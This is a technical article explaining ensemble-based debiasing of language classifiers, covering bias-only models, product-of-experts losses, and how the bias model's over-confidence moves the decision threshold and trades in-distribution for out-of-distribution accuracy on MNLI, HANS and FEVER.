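# Over-confident shortcut models and the trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy in debiased classifiers

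## Shortcuts, bias-only models and how ensemble debiasing works

Ensemble-based debiasing methods train a classifier on data that contain a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. A simple model first learns to predict the label from the shortcut alone. Its probabilities then correct the training of a stronger model, which is the classifier people will use. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2019 and 2021 on language tasks, usually with the 110-million-parameter version of BERT, a pretrained language model, as the main model.

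The standard example comes from natural language inference, where a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference dataset (MNLI) has about 393,000 labelled training pairs. To make it, crowd workers took a given sentence and wrote three hypotheses, one per label, and their writing habits left patterns in the data. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The label was "entailment" in 2,158 of them and something else in 261. A classifier that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis will therefore be right on almost nine in ten of these pairs, even though it ignores who did what to whom.

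To find out whether trained models do this, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It covers three versions of the overlap rule: the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order, it is an unbroken run of words from the premise, or it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. For each version they wrote five sentence templates on which the rule succeeds and five on which it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. HANS has two labels, and an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as "non-entailment". BERT, trained on MNLI, was almost always right on the half where the rule succeeds, but fell far below chance (50%) on the other half. It reached 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge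 called the lawyer" with "The lawyer called the judge". Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data made the failure less severe, but this requires someone to write such pairs for every shortcut, which debiasing methods try to avoid.

Word overlap is the shortcut here (many authors call a shortcut a "dataset bias"). The signal consists of the features whose relation to the label stays the same across datasets, which for sentence pairs is roughly what the sentences mean. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) defines the distinction by comparing the training and test distributions. The shortcut may be equally common in both, but the probability of the label given the shortcut changes. He, Zha and Wang did not simply delete the feature because the problem is its relation to the label, and removing the shared words from two sentences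 would also remove much of their meaning.

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data, such as MNLI's development set, where the shortcut still works. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label, or predicts the wrong one, as in HANS.

A classifier gives each label a probability, and it is calibrated if those probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the cases to which it gives 0.8 for "entailment", 80% should be entailments. If it gives 0.95 to those same cases, it is over-confident, and if it gives 0.6, it is under-confident. A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against predicted probability. Calibration is separate from accuracy, so even a model with access only to word overlap can be perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches how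 often it is right.

### The other test sets

A second well-known shortcut in MNLI uses only the hypothesis. Workers who had to write a contradiction often just negated the premise, so hypotheses containing "no" or "never" are often labelled "contradiction", whatever the premise. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the central study of badly calibrated shortcut models, tests for this shortcut with two "hard" subsets of MNLI. Hard-CD ("classifier detected") contains the pairs that a classifier trained only on hypotheses gets wrong. Hard-SP ("surface pattern") contains the pairs whose label goes against the typical wording of their hypothesis. A weakness of Hard-CD is that its contents depend on the errors of one classifier.

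FEVER is a fact verification dataset that pairs each claim with evidence from Wikipedia, which supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to decide. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims without the evidence. It still reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label. Wording explains much of this. Annotators had written false claims by altering true ones, often with a negation, and 83% of the training claims containing "did not" were labeled "refutes". To test whether world knowledge explained the result instead, Schuster and colleagues also trained a smaller claim-only classifier twice, once with pretrained word vectors and once with random ones. The scores were 57.3% and 54.1%, so world knowledge can account for little of the result.

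For testing, they built Fever-Symmetric. For example, given the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and evidence that he is, they wrote a second pair in which both the claim and the evidence say he is American. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs creates two more, in which the evidence refutes the claim. Each claim therefore appears once with each label, so a model that sees only the claim can do no better than chance. They expanded 239 original pairs to 956 this way, and human annotators agreed with the labels in 94% of a sample. A leading FEVER system of the time scored 81.8% on the ordinary development pairs and 58.7% on the newly written ones. Later studies report results on both this test set and a second version of it.

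### Building a bias-only model

The simple model in the two-model scheme is the bias-only model. It is meant to predict the label from the shortcut alone, and there are several ways to build one.

If the shortcut is known and easy to describe, researchers design features for it by hand. For word overlap, Xiong and colleagues used the features from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019). These are whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise, whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, what fraction of the words the two sentences share, and how similar their word vectors are (mean, minimum and maximum). A small classifier turns these features into probabilities.

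If the shortcut sits in one half of the input, a bias-only model can be trained on that half alone. A hypothesis-only model for MNLI or a claim-only model for FEVER cannot do the real task because it sees only one of the two texts, so any accuracy above chance is suspect. On MNLI, where always predicting the most frequent label gives 35.4% accuracy, He et al. found that BERT reached 52.5% with the hypothesis alone, and a classifier using hand-crafted features (overlap, negation, sentence length) reached 65.4%. As expected of a shortcut model, the hand-crafted classifier never correctly identified a non-entailment on HANS.

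A model given only partial input can still learn more than shortcuts. He et al. also tested a bag-of-words model, which uses all the words of both sentences but not their order. It scored 66.1%, and some of that score is legitimate, since the words of a sentence narrow down its meaning. Correcting for such a model removes useful signal along with the shortcut.

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) built bias-only models without knowing the shortcut in advance, relying on large models' tendency to learn surface patterns first. They added an artificial code for the label to part of MNLI and trained BERT on it. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test pairs whose code gave the right label and almost 0% on pairs whose code gave the wrong label. A model with very little training should therefore serve as a bias-only model. For MNLI, they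 trained BERT on 2,000 examples for three epochs (passes through the data). Ten such "shallow" models, each with a different random seed, scored 79–85% on the pairs that an overlap classifier solves and 56–59% on the rest. They showed a similar gap for the hypothesis-only shortcut.

A BERT trained on 5,000 examples for one epoch gave most of its predicted labels a probability of around 0.4, barely above the one third expected from random guessing. Utama and colleagues thought this confidence was too low to identify the examples that the shortcut solves. They therefore looked for training settings at which more than 90% of the predictions had a probability above 0.9 while accuracy on unseen training examples stayed between 60% and 70%. A model that meets both criteria is over-confident by the definition above.

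Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, limited the model's size instead of its training. They trained TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters, on all of MNLI. It reached 67% accuracy on MNLI and 0.4% on the non-entailment half of HANS. They then sorted by hand 1,000 training examples that it got confidently wrong. In nearly all of them, it had predicted either contradiction, mostly when the hypothesis contained a negation, or entailment, mostly when the premise and hypothesis shared many words. Researchers had already found these two shortcuts by hand.

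### From a product of probabilities to a training loss

The bias-only model is useful because of a formula that splits the prediction in two. Write X for the whole input and Y for the label. Then

P(Y | X) ∝ P(Y | shortcut) · P(Y | signal) / P(Y),

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling, so that the probabilities of the labels sum to one". Clark and colleagues derive it in three steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | shortcut, signal) ∝ P(Y | signal) · P(shortcut | Y, signal).
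2. Assume that shortcut and signal are independent given the label. The last factor then shrinks to P(shortcut | Y).
3. By Bayes' rule again, P(shortcut | Y) ∝ P(Y | shortcut) / P(Y).

Suppose two labels are equally common, and for one pair the overlap alone makes entailment 80% likely while the meaning alone makes it 30% likely. The products are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for entailment and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for non-entailment, so on data like the training data the probability of entailment is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. To reverse the formula, we divide 0.63 by 0.8 and 0.37 by 0.2, then rescale. This gives 0.30 for entailment, which is the probability based on the signal (the meaning) alone, without having to build a model of the signal.

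All of this leans on the second step. Independence given the label means that, among pairs with the same label, the amount of overlap carries no further information about the signal. Clark and colleagues themselves call the assumption often too strong, and they built a case in which it fails. At the start of each MNLI hypothesis they put a token that usually gave the label away, and at the end a marker that showed whether the first token was informative or random. The bias-only model had access to the first token alone. Where the marker showed that the token was random, an unbiased classifier would give the label it named a probability of one third on average. The debiased classifier gave 22.5%. It had learnt to subtract the bias-only model's guess in advance, so that the two together came out right during training. (Their answer was Learned-Mixin, a variant that lets the main model set the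 weight of the bias-only model for each input.)

The same decomposition also follows from assumptions about how people assemble datasets. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, studied a dataset of question pairs from the website Quora, where the task is to spot duplicates. Three counts of how often questions appear in the dataset, and with which partners, predicted the label with 79.6% accuracy against a 50% baseline, without using the text of the questions. They traced this to the way the examples were selected. Xiong and colleagues proved that the decomposition follows from three assumptions: the counts are unrelated to the label in some neutral population, the dataset's makers decide whether to collect a positive or a negative example based only on the counts, and they keep an example only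 if its label matches what they wanted.

Three methods turn the formula into a training procedure. For a given input, let b(y) and m(y) be the probabilities that the bias-only model and the main model assign to label y. All three methods keep the bias-only model fixed while training the main model, and use only the main model at test time.

**Product of experts** multiplies the two sets of probabilities, rescales the products to sum to 1, and applies cross-entropy loss to the result. For an example with correct label y, the loss is −log [ m(y) b(y) / Σₖ m(k) b(k) ], where the sum is over all labels.

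**DRiFt** (Debias by Residual Fitting), by He and colleagues, adds the two models' raw scores (logits) before converting them into probabilities. Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so in theory this is the same loss written differently.

**Inverse reweighting**, from Zhang and colleagues, keeps the two models' outputs separate. It divides each example's loss by the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the correct label. The loss is then −(1 / b(y)) · log m(y), so examples that the shortcut gets wrong count for more.

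Product of experts, DRiFt and inverse reweighting have the same optimum. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted distribution equals the true one. In product of experts and DRiFt, the predicted distribution is the rescaled product m(y) b(y), so at the optimum m(y) b(y) ∝ P(y | X), which gives m(y) ∝ P(y | X) / b(y). In inverse reweighting, the average loss on a given input is −Σₖ [P(k | X) / b(k)] · log m(k). This is ordinary cross-entropy with P(k | X) / b(k) in place of the true distribution, so its minimum is also at m(y) ∝ P(y | X) / b(y).

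Two steps assume that the labels are balanced. First, the weight that Zhang and colleagues first derived also contains the overall frequency of each label, and it reduces to 1 / b(y) when the labels are equally common. Second, interpreting the optimum as the signal requires balance, because dividing P(Y | X) by P(Y | shortcut) leaves P(Y | signal) / P(Y), and P(Y) drops out only if it is the same for every label. Clark and colleagues ignored this factor because the three labels in MNLI are about equally frequent.

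A related scheme weights each example by 1 − b(y). Clark and colleagues used it as a baseline, and Utama and colleagues used it as one of their main methods. It has the same optimum as the others with two labels but not with three. Results for "reweighting" in this literature can refer to either scheme.

The argument also requires b(y) to equal P(y | shortcut). If the bias-only model picks the right label but assigns it the wrong probability, the main model divides by the wrong number and does not end up with the signal.

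### Better out of distribution, worse in distribution

These methods improve accuracy on the challenge sets. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), product of experts with a claim-only model gained 9.8 points on Fever-Symmetric. But Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) pointed out in *Mind the Trade-off* that the gains came at the expense of accuracy on the original test data, and asked whether such models had learnt to understand language better or had merely acquired a different bias. Xiong and colleagues' figures show this pattern with the same main model throughout. They are mean percentage accuracies over five runs, with the bias-only models used as trained, without further adjustment.

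| Bias-only model | Test set | Ordinary training | Product of experts | DRiFt | Inverse reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap features | MNLI (ID) | 84.2 | 82.8 | 81.8 | 82.5 |
| | HANS (OOD) | 61.2 | 68.1 | 66.5 | 68.4 |
| Hypothesis-only | MNLI (ID) | 84.2 | 83.2 | 83.5 | 83.1 |
| | Hard-CD (OOD) | 76.8 | 79.4 | 79.5 | 78.4 |
| | Hard-SP (OOD) | 72.6 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 77.1 |
| Shallow BERT | MNLI (ID) | 84.2 | 80.7 | 80.2 | 78.7 |
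| | HANS (OOD) | 61.2 | 69.0 | 69.1 | 64.7 |
| Claim-only | FEVER (ID) | 87.1 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 84.3 |
| | Fever-Symmetric v1 (OOD) | 56.5 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 60.8 |

Debiasing raises every OOD score and lowers every ID score. HANS scores vary between runs, with standard deviations of up to 4 points, so small differences between methods there mean little. The ID scores on MNLI are much steadier (except for inverse reweighting with the shallow model), so a loss of one to four points is unlikely to be due to chance. In the experiments of Sanh and colleagues, product of experts with TinyBERT also raised accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS, from 26.7% to 56.4%, and lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 81.4%. The size of the ID loss depends on the bias model and the main model. When He and colleagues applied DRiFt to BERT with a hypothesis-only model, MNLI accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 84.3%.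 With hand-crafted features it fell to 81.7%, and an older, weaker main model fell from 72.2% to 58.8%.

Some loss of ID accuracy is expected. In the worked example, the best guess on data like the training data is "entailment", which is right 63% of the time, but a perfectly debiased classifier answers "non-entailment" and is right 37% of the time. Any method that ignores the shortcut loses ID accuracy wherever the shortcut would have changed the answer. He et al. gave this as one of two reasons for the drop. The other was that the correction shrinks the effective amount of training data, because examples that the bias-only model already solves contribute little.

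Neither reason shows how much of the loss is avoidable. The largest losses on MNLI, between 3.5 and 5.5 points, came with the shallow BERT as the bias-only model. Utama and colleagues saw a similar drop and suspected that it came from lost training data, because a shallow model picks up several shortcuts at once and more examples are then down-weighted. But the recipe for this model also deliberately selects for probabilities above 0.9 at an accuracy below 70%, so over-confidence could also explain the loss. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

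## Theory: how the bias-only model's confidence moves the decision threshold

With two labels, the correction makes the bias-only model's probability the main model's decision threshold. If that probability is too extreme, the threshold moves too far, and the main model predicts the other label even where the meaning of the sentences supports the shortcut's label. Xiong and colleagues proved one theorem about OOD performance and one about ID performance, and both follow from this threshold. The theorems apply to product of experts, DRiFt and inverse reweighting, which share the same optimum. They do not cover Learned-Mixin, because its trainable weight changes the correction during training.

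### The threshold rule

Suppose the labels are "entailment" (class 0) and "non-entailment" (class 1), and that they are equally common. For a given pair of sentences, let

- a = P(Y = 0 | X), the probability of entailment given the whole input,
- b = P(Y = 0 | shortcut), the probability given the word overlap alone,
- s = P(Y = 0 | signal), the probability given the meaning alone,
- q = the bias-only model's probability of entailment, which ought to equal b.

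At the optimum, the main model's probabilities are proportional to a/q for entailment and (1 − a)/(1 − q) for non-entailment. It therefore predicts entailment when

a/q > (1 − a)/(1 − q).

Multiplying both sides by q(1 − q) gives a − aq > q − aq, so the ideal debiased model predicts entailment exactly when a > q.

An ordinary classifier uses a threshold of 1/2. On data like the training data no threshold does better, because a is the true probability of entailment there. A different threshold reproduces the labels that the signal alone would give. In odds, the decomposition from the previous section reads

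a/(1 − a) = b/(1 − b) × s/(1 − s).

The signal favours entailment when s is above 1/2, which makes the last factor greater than 1. This happens exactly when a is greater than b, so the threshold on a that follows the signal is b. The best threshold for ID accuracy is 1/2, and the threshold in use is q.

By the same algebra, the debiased model predicts entailment when the odds from the signal, s/(1 − s), exceed the odds of q divided by the odds of b. If q equals b, this ratio is 1 and any s above 1/2 is enough. If b is 0.8 but q is 0.95, the ratio is 19/4, or 4.75, and s must exceed 0.83. The model then labels a pair "non-entailment" even if its meaning makes entailment 75% likely and its overlap also favours entailment. In a two-label task, the recipe for the shallow BERT would give about the same threshold, since s must also exceed 0.83 when q = 0.9 and b = 0.65.

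This correction resembles a much older one for unequal class frequencies. Among all inputs with the same overlap, b is the proportion of entailments, so debiasing corrects for class frequency separately at each level of overlap. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* gives a two-class theorem for how to change the proportion of negative training examples so that a standard learning method makes the best decisions when some errors are worse than others. Researchers working on imbalanced data subtract the logarithm of each class's frequency from its logit. As *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes, this is optimal when only the class frequencies change, and with two classes it amounts to moving the threshold. The frequencies can be counted in those settings, but in debiasing they come from the bias-only model, which may be wrong about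 them.

### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers that do not come from any of the papers. The inputs are those whose overlap makes entailment 80% likely, so b = 0.8. Across the whole dataset, the signal strength s takes the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 equally often.

Of the four strengths, the higher ones are more common among inputs with b = 0.8, because most of these inputs are entailments, which usually have a high s. A fraction s/2 of all entailments and (1 − s)/2 of all non-entailments have strength s, so its share among these inputs is 0.8 × s/2 + 0.2 × (1 − s)/2.

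For the OOD test, suppose the same four kinds of input occur but overlap no longer predicts the label. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, 2021) defines such a distribution as one in which the shortcut and the label are independent. The probability of entailment is then s, and each kind makes up a quarter of the inputs.

| s (signal alone) | a (whole input, ID) | Share of ID inputs | Share of OOD inputs |
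|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.973 | 37% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 0.903 | 31% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.632 | 19% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.308 | 13% | 25% |

The threshold rule now gives the accuracy of the ideal debiased model for every possible q:

| q | Inputs labelled "entailment" | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.308 | all | 80% | 50% |
| 0.308 to 0.632 | s = 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 | 85% | 70% |
| 0.632 to 0.903 | s = 0.9 and 0.7 | 80% | 80% |
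| 0.903 to 0.973 | s = 0.9 | 55% | 70% |
| Above 0.973 | none | 20% | 50% |

At q = 0.5 there is no correction, and the main model scores 85% ID and 70% OOD. An under-confident bias-only model with q = 0.6 leaves both scores unchanged. At the calibrated value, q = 0.8, the main model loses 5 points ID and gains 10 points OOD. At q = 0.95 it scores 55% ID and 70% OOD, which is 30 points worse ID than without debiasing and no better OOD. At q = 0.98 it labels every one of these inputs "non-entailment", although four in five are entailments in the training data.

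(Inputs whose overlap makes entailment only 20% likely are the mirror image and give the same accuracies. A dataset with equal numbers of both has balanced labels, as the rule requires.)

### Where accuracy is traded and where it is lost

The pattern in the example is general. When b is above 1/2, raising q slightly changes the prediction only for inputs whose a lies just above the old threshold, which switch from entailment to non-entailment. The probability of classifying such an input correctly changes from a to 1 − a on ID data, and from s to 1 − s on OOD data where the shortcut is uninformative.

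As q rises from 1/2 to b, the inputs whose predictions change have a above 1/2 and s below 1/2, so ID accuracy falls and OOD accuracy rises. Once q is above b, the inputs whose predictions change have both a and s above 1/2, so both accuracies fall, or stay level if no inputs lie in that range. Moving q below 1/2 also lowers both accuracies or leaves them level.

Every sensible choice of q therefore lies between 1/2, which is best for ID accuracy alone, and b, which is best for OOD accuracy alone.

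Over-confidence and under-confidence cause different mistakes. If the bias-only model is over-confident (q > b), the debiased model labels inputs with a between b and q "non-entailment", although the ordinary classifier and the signal agree that they are entailments. This is a false reversal. If the bias-only model is under-confident (1/2 < q < b), the debiased model keeps the ordinary classifier's "entailment" label for inputs with a between q and b, although the signal favours non-entailment. This is a false agreement. Calibrating an over-confident bias-only model should therefore be able to raise both ID and OOD accuracy, while calibrating an under-confident one should be able to raise OOD accuracy only by lowering ID accuracy.

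### Theorem 2: the loss in distribution

Xiong and colleagues measure ID performance by how often the debiased model agrees with the best possible classifier for the training distribution. Their Theorem 2 shows that the two disagree exactly when the bias-only model assigns that classifier's label a higher probability than the label's true probability given the whole input.

Under the threshold rule, the debiased model disagrees with the best label when a lies between 1/2 and q. If a is above 1/2, the best label is entailment, and the model disagrees when q is greater than a. If a is below 1/2, the best label is non-entailment, and the model disagrees when q is less than a. As q moves further from 1/2, the interval between 1/2 and q grows, so the number of disagreements cannot fall. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the ID error cannot decrease as the bias-only model's uncertainty range widens.

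The accuracy lost by disagreeing with the best classifier depends on how probable its labels are. Reversing a label that has probability a lowers expected accuracy on that input by 2a − 1, which is 0.02 when a = 0.51 and 0.8 when a = 0.9. In the worked example, disagreement rises from 0% of inputs at q = 0.5 to 19% at q = 0.8 and 50% at q = 0.95, while the loss in accuracy rises from 0 to 5 and then to 30 points.

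Splitting the interval from 1/2 to q at b also divides the ID loss into two parts. Inputs with a between 1/2 and b account for the loss that remains under perfect calibration, which is unavoidable for any classifier that predicts the labels the signal favours. Inputs with a between b and q account for the loss that over-confidence adds, which calibration can avoid. In the example, 5 of the 30 points are unavoidable and 25 are avoidable. Among inputs with the same overlap, each avoidable reversal adds more ID loss than any unavoidable one, because a is higher and the loss grows with a. Slight over-confidence in the bias-only model can therefore add more ID loss than the correction itself.

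*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows how much accuracy a classifier can lose by ignoring a shortcut completely. In its ColorMNIST experiment on images of digits, the shape of the digit gives the right label 75% of the time, and colour predicts the label in a way that differs between datasets. A classifier trained on grey images scored 72.1%, while one trained on labelled, coloured images from the test dataset scored 89.9%. The gap of about 18 points arises because colour is informative within any one of these datasets. A badly calibrated bias-only model can't explain the gap, since neither classifier used one.

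### Theorem 1: the loss out of distribution

Xiong and colleagues measure OOD performance by counting how often the debiased model gives the label that the signal favours, separately for each group of inputs with the same score q. A group's calibration error is the difference between q and the actual proportion of entailments in the group.

Inputs with the same score can have different values of b. Theorem 1 assumes that, for these inputs, b stays within ε of a central value l₀. Under this assumption, once the calibration error exceeds a threshold δ, performance declines as the error grows, or stays level if no inputs lie between the old and new values of q. The proof in the appendix has minor errors in a sign and a constant, but the result also follows from the threshold rule.

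Suppose b ranges from 0.75 to 0.85 within a group, so l₀ = 0.8 and ε = 0.05. While q is inside this range, raising it removes false agreements among the inputs whose b is higher than q but creates false reversals among those whose b is lower. The net effect depends on how many there are of each, so a small calibration error may do no harm and could even help. Once q is above 0.85, it is too high for every input, and raising it further only adds false reversals. Below 0.75, it is too low for every input, and lowering it further only adds false agreements. The actual proportion of entailments is the average of b, so it also lies between 0.75 and 0.85. An error of more than 0.1, or 2ε, therefore always puts q outside the range. This is why the theorem needs an error threshold, and why δ is below 2ε unless the signal is very certain.

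The spread ε also matters because calibration guarantees only that q equals the average of b in each group, and a useless bias-only model can meet that condition. With balanced labels, a model that gives 0.5 to every input is perfectly calibrated but leaves the threshold at 1/2. If the true values of b are 0.2 and 0.8, then ε must be above 0.3, and 2ε is above 0.6. The score of 0.5 matches the actual proportion exactly, and any other score would miss it by at most 0.5, which is less than 2ε. The theorem therefore implies nothing about such a model when the signal is uncertain. For good debiasing, a bias-only model must be calibrated and also separate inputs with different values of b.

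### Why a certain signal makes calibration error harmless

The damage also depends on how many inputs have s between b and q, and there may be none. Xiong and colleagues describe this with α, the lowest probability that the signal assigns to the more likely label on any input. If α is 0.95, s is always at least 0.95 or at most 0.05.

With b = 0.8 and α = 0.95, the signal multiplies or divides the odds of 4 by at least 19, so a is either above 0.987 or below 0.174. No input lies in between, so every q from 0.174 to 0.987 gives the same labels. With α = 0.6, the signal can change the odds by as little as a factor of 1.5, and the empty interval shrinks to 0.727–0.857. A score of 0.95 would do no harm in the first case but could cause false reversals in the second.

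The spread of b narrows the safe interval further. If b ranges from 0.75 to 0.85, the debiased model follows the signal for every q between 0.23 and 0.98 when α is 0.95, but only between 0.79 and 0.82 when α is 0.6. Theorem 1 accounts for this by giving δ two forms. If α is below

1/2 + ε / (2l₀(1 − l₀) + 2ε²),

then δ is less than 2ε. Above that value, δ is larger and its bounds rise with α. For l₀ = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, the change comes at an α of about 0.65.

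Xiong and colleagues chose language tasks for this reason. They cite evidence that a sentence pair often has a distribution of labels rather than a single correct one, which makes the signal uncertain. But α is a minimum over all inputs, so a single ambiguous pair can bring it close to 1/2 even if nearly every other pair in the dataset is clear. α can rule out harm, but it is a poor guide to the amount of harm, which depends on how many inputs have a value of a between b and q.

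If the signal is stronger than the shortcut (α > b), a falls on the same side of 1/2 as s for every input with that overlap. The ordinary classifier already gives the labels the signal indicates, so debiasing has nothing to correct and does not lower ID accuracy. The ideal main model needs debiasing only for inputs where the shortcut is stronger than the signal.

### Test sets where the shortcut points the wrong way

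So far, OOD accuracy has meant accuracy on data where the shortcut is uninformative, as in Fever-Symmetric and HANS as a whole. In Hard-CD and Hard-SP, however, the hypothesis-only shortcut favours the wrong label.

An over-confident bias-only model can help on such data. Suppose that high overlap makes entailment only 20% likely in the worked example's test set, and that the signal is as informative as before. The ideal debiased model then scores 55% at q = 0.5, 80% at q = 0.8 and 85% at q = 0.95. At q = 0.95 the classifier is biased against entailment, which improves accuracy here because most high-overlap test examples are not entailment. The best threshold for this test set is about 0.94, well above the calibrated value of 0.8.

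Theorem 1 is unaffected because it concerns agreement with the signal, not accuracy on a particular test set. A fall in accuracy on Hard-CD after calibration would therefore not contradict the theory, and a classifier could score high there without relying only on the signal. The non-entailment half of HANS has the same problem when used alone, since a classifier that never predicts entailment gets every example right.

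### Three labels

MNLI and FEVER have three labels, so the two-label theorems do not strictly apply to them. Xiong and colleagues write that both theorems generalise "with a more complex form". Half of Theorem 2's condition still holds with three labels. If the bias-only model gives the best label a probability higher than its true probability, the debiased model must choose another label. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so at least one other label must have a true probability higher than the bias-only model gives it, and therefore a higher ratio of true to bias-only probability than the best label.

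The converse does not hold. Suppose the true probabilities of three labels are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the bias-only model assigns them 0.45, 0.2 and 0.35. Dividing the true probabilities by the bias-only model's gives 1.11, 2 and 0.29, so the debiased model picks the second label instead of the first, even though the bias-only model underestimates the first. With three labels, a prediction can change because the bias-only model underestimates a label other than the most likely one, so checking only the most likely label is not enough.

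The link between confidence and error still holds for one important kind of miscalibration. Suppose the bias-only model's logits are correct except that a common factor t multiplies them all. At t = 0 it gives every label the same probability, at t = 1 it is exactly right, and above 1 it is over-confident. For any two labels j and k, the debiased model's log-odds are

log(aⱼ/aₖ) − t · log(bⱼ/bₖ),

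which is a straight line in t. At t = 0 the best label is ahead of each rival. If a rival overtakes it at some value of t, the line has crossed zero and cannot cross back, so the best label stays behind that rival for every larger t. ID disagreement therefore cannot fall as t grows, whatever the number of labels.

The debiased model follows the signal at t = 1 if the labels are balanced. The same reasoning shows that disagreement with the signal cannot fall as t moves away from 1 in either direction. This guarantee does not extend to other forms of miscalibration, such as a bias-only model that is over-confident about "contradiction" and under-confident about "neutral".

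Label balance also matters when there are two labels. If 70% of all training examples are entailments, the decomposition also divides by the odds of 0.7. For b = 0.8, the threshold that makes decisions follow the signal is then 0.63, so a perfectly calibrated q of 0.8 moves the threshold too far.

### When the shortcut and the signal are not independent

The decomposition assumes that shortcut and signal are independent given the label. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* makes the same assumption, but its purpose is to help a classifier make good use of a shortcut in a new dataset. Its method adds the predictions from the two kinds of feature, and the sum of logits in its central theorem is another form of the decomposition. The predictions must be calibrated here too, because otherwise the sum gives one of them too much weight. Calibration improved the results in the ColorMNIST experiment.

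One of the study's synthetic datasets breaks the assumption. The signal is a fair coin flip that gives the right label 75% of the time. The shortcut depends on both the label and the signal. The dataset's equations imply that the shortcut alone carries no information about the label, but together with the signal it predicts the label well in training. An ordinary classifier learnt to use the combination and scored only 11.6% on test data where the relation had changed.

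Ensemble debiasing could not have corrected this. A bias-only model that sees only the shortcut would assign every input a probability of 0.5 and be perfectly calibrated, so the threshold would stay at 0.5. The example is artificial, but shortcuts that work only in combination with other features are plausible in language. For example, a negation in the hypothesis may matter more for some premises than for others.

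Violating the assumption does not always cause a failure. The study's own method reached 88.6% on the same dataset, close to the possible 90%. The study tentatively suggests that the violation may be weak in the test data, or that a weaker condition may be enough. Unlike ordinary ensemble debiasing, the method also learns from unlabelled test data, so the result is little evidence of how robust debiasing itself is.

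A second justification for using b as the threshold does not require independence. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) starts from group-balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to every combination of label and shortcut value. If each input has one definite shortcut value, the best classifier for this measure subtracts the logarithm of each group's frequency from the ordinary classifier's logits. With two labels, the groups compared for a given input have the same shortcut value and differ only in the label, so their frequencies are in the ratio b to 1 − b. The classifier therefore again predicts entailment when a exceeds b.

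Even when the decomposition fails, debiasing with a calibrated bias-only model therefore still gives the best accuracy on data where each level of overlap has equally many entailments and non-entailments, provided the inputs within each group stay the same. However, the resulting classifier may not use only the signal.

### The assumption of an ideal main model

Both theorems assume that the main model reaches the exact optimum of its loss, which requires unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) criticises the equivalent assumption in work on class imbalance. Correcting with the observed class frequencies is right only if the model has learnt P(Y | X) accurately, so the paper argues for estimating the effective frequencies from the model's own predictions instead. Likewise, if the main model here has learnt a distorted version of a, then q = b may not be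 the threshold at which it follows the signal.

A large network may also respond to the correction less than the theory predicts. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) analyses a model with more parameters than it needs to fit the data. It finds that training this model by gradient descent with a fixed adjustment to each class's logit is equivalent to ordinary training followed by a shift in the model's output biases. This result does not carry over directly to debiasing, where the adjustment varies from input to input. A network that fits every training label exactly also behaves as if a were close to 0 or 1 for each training example, so few values of q would change any label. For reweighting, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* had already argued that changing the balance of training examples has little effect on the classifiers that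 some standard methods produce.

BERT's results on HANS show that a real main model can be far from ideal. The pairs that swap subject and object would be clear to any reader, yet BERT got none of them right. Suppose the meaning makes entailment 1% likely and the overlap makes it 89% likely, as in MNLI. Then a is about 0.08, and an ideal classifier would answer correctly without any debiasing. BERT failed because it had not learnt to use a clear signal, and the theory doesn't account for this because it assumes an ideal main model.

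We can keep the threshold rule by reading s as what the network has extracted from the meaning so far, which may be much less certain than the meaning itself. The rule then explains why over-confidence could matter even for unambiguous sentences. But s then depends on training, which the correction influences by changing how much each example contributes.

The ID losses with the shallow BERT could come from over-confidence or from a loss of effective training data, the two explanations left by the previous section. The theory assumes an ideal main model with unlimited data, so in it only the threshold can cause a loss. In practice, the two causes are hard to separate, even by calibrating the bias-only model. Lowering an over-confident q moves the threshold back but also restores some weight to the examples that the shortcut solves, so calibration should raise accuracy under either explanation.

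## Measurement: reliability diagrams of bias-only models

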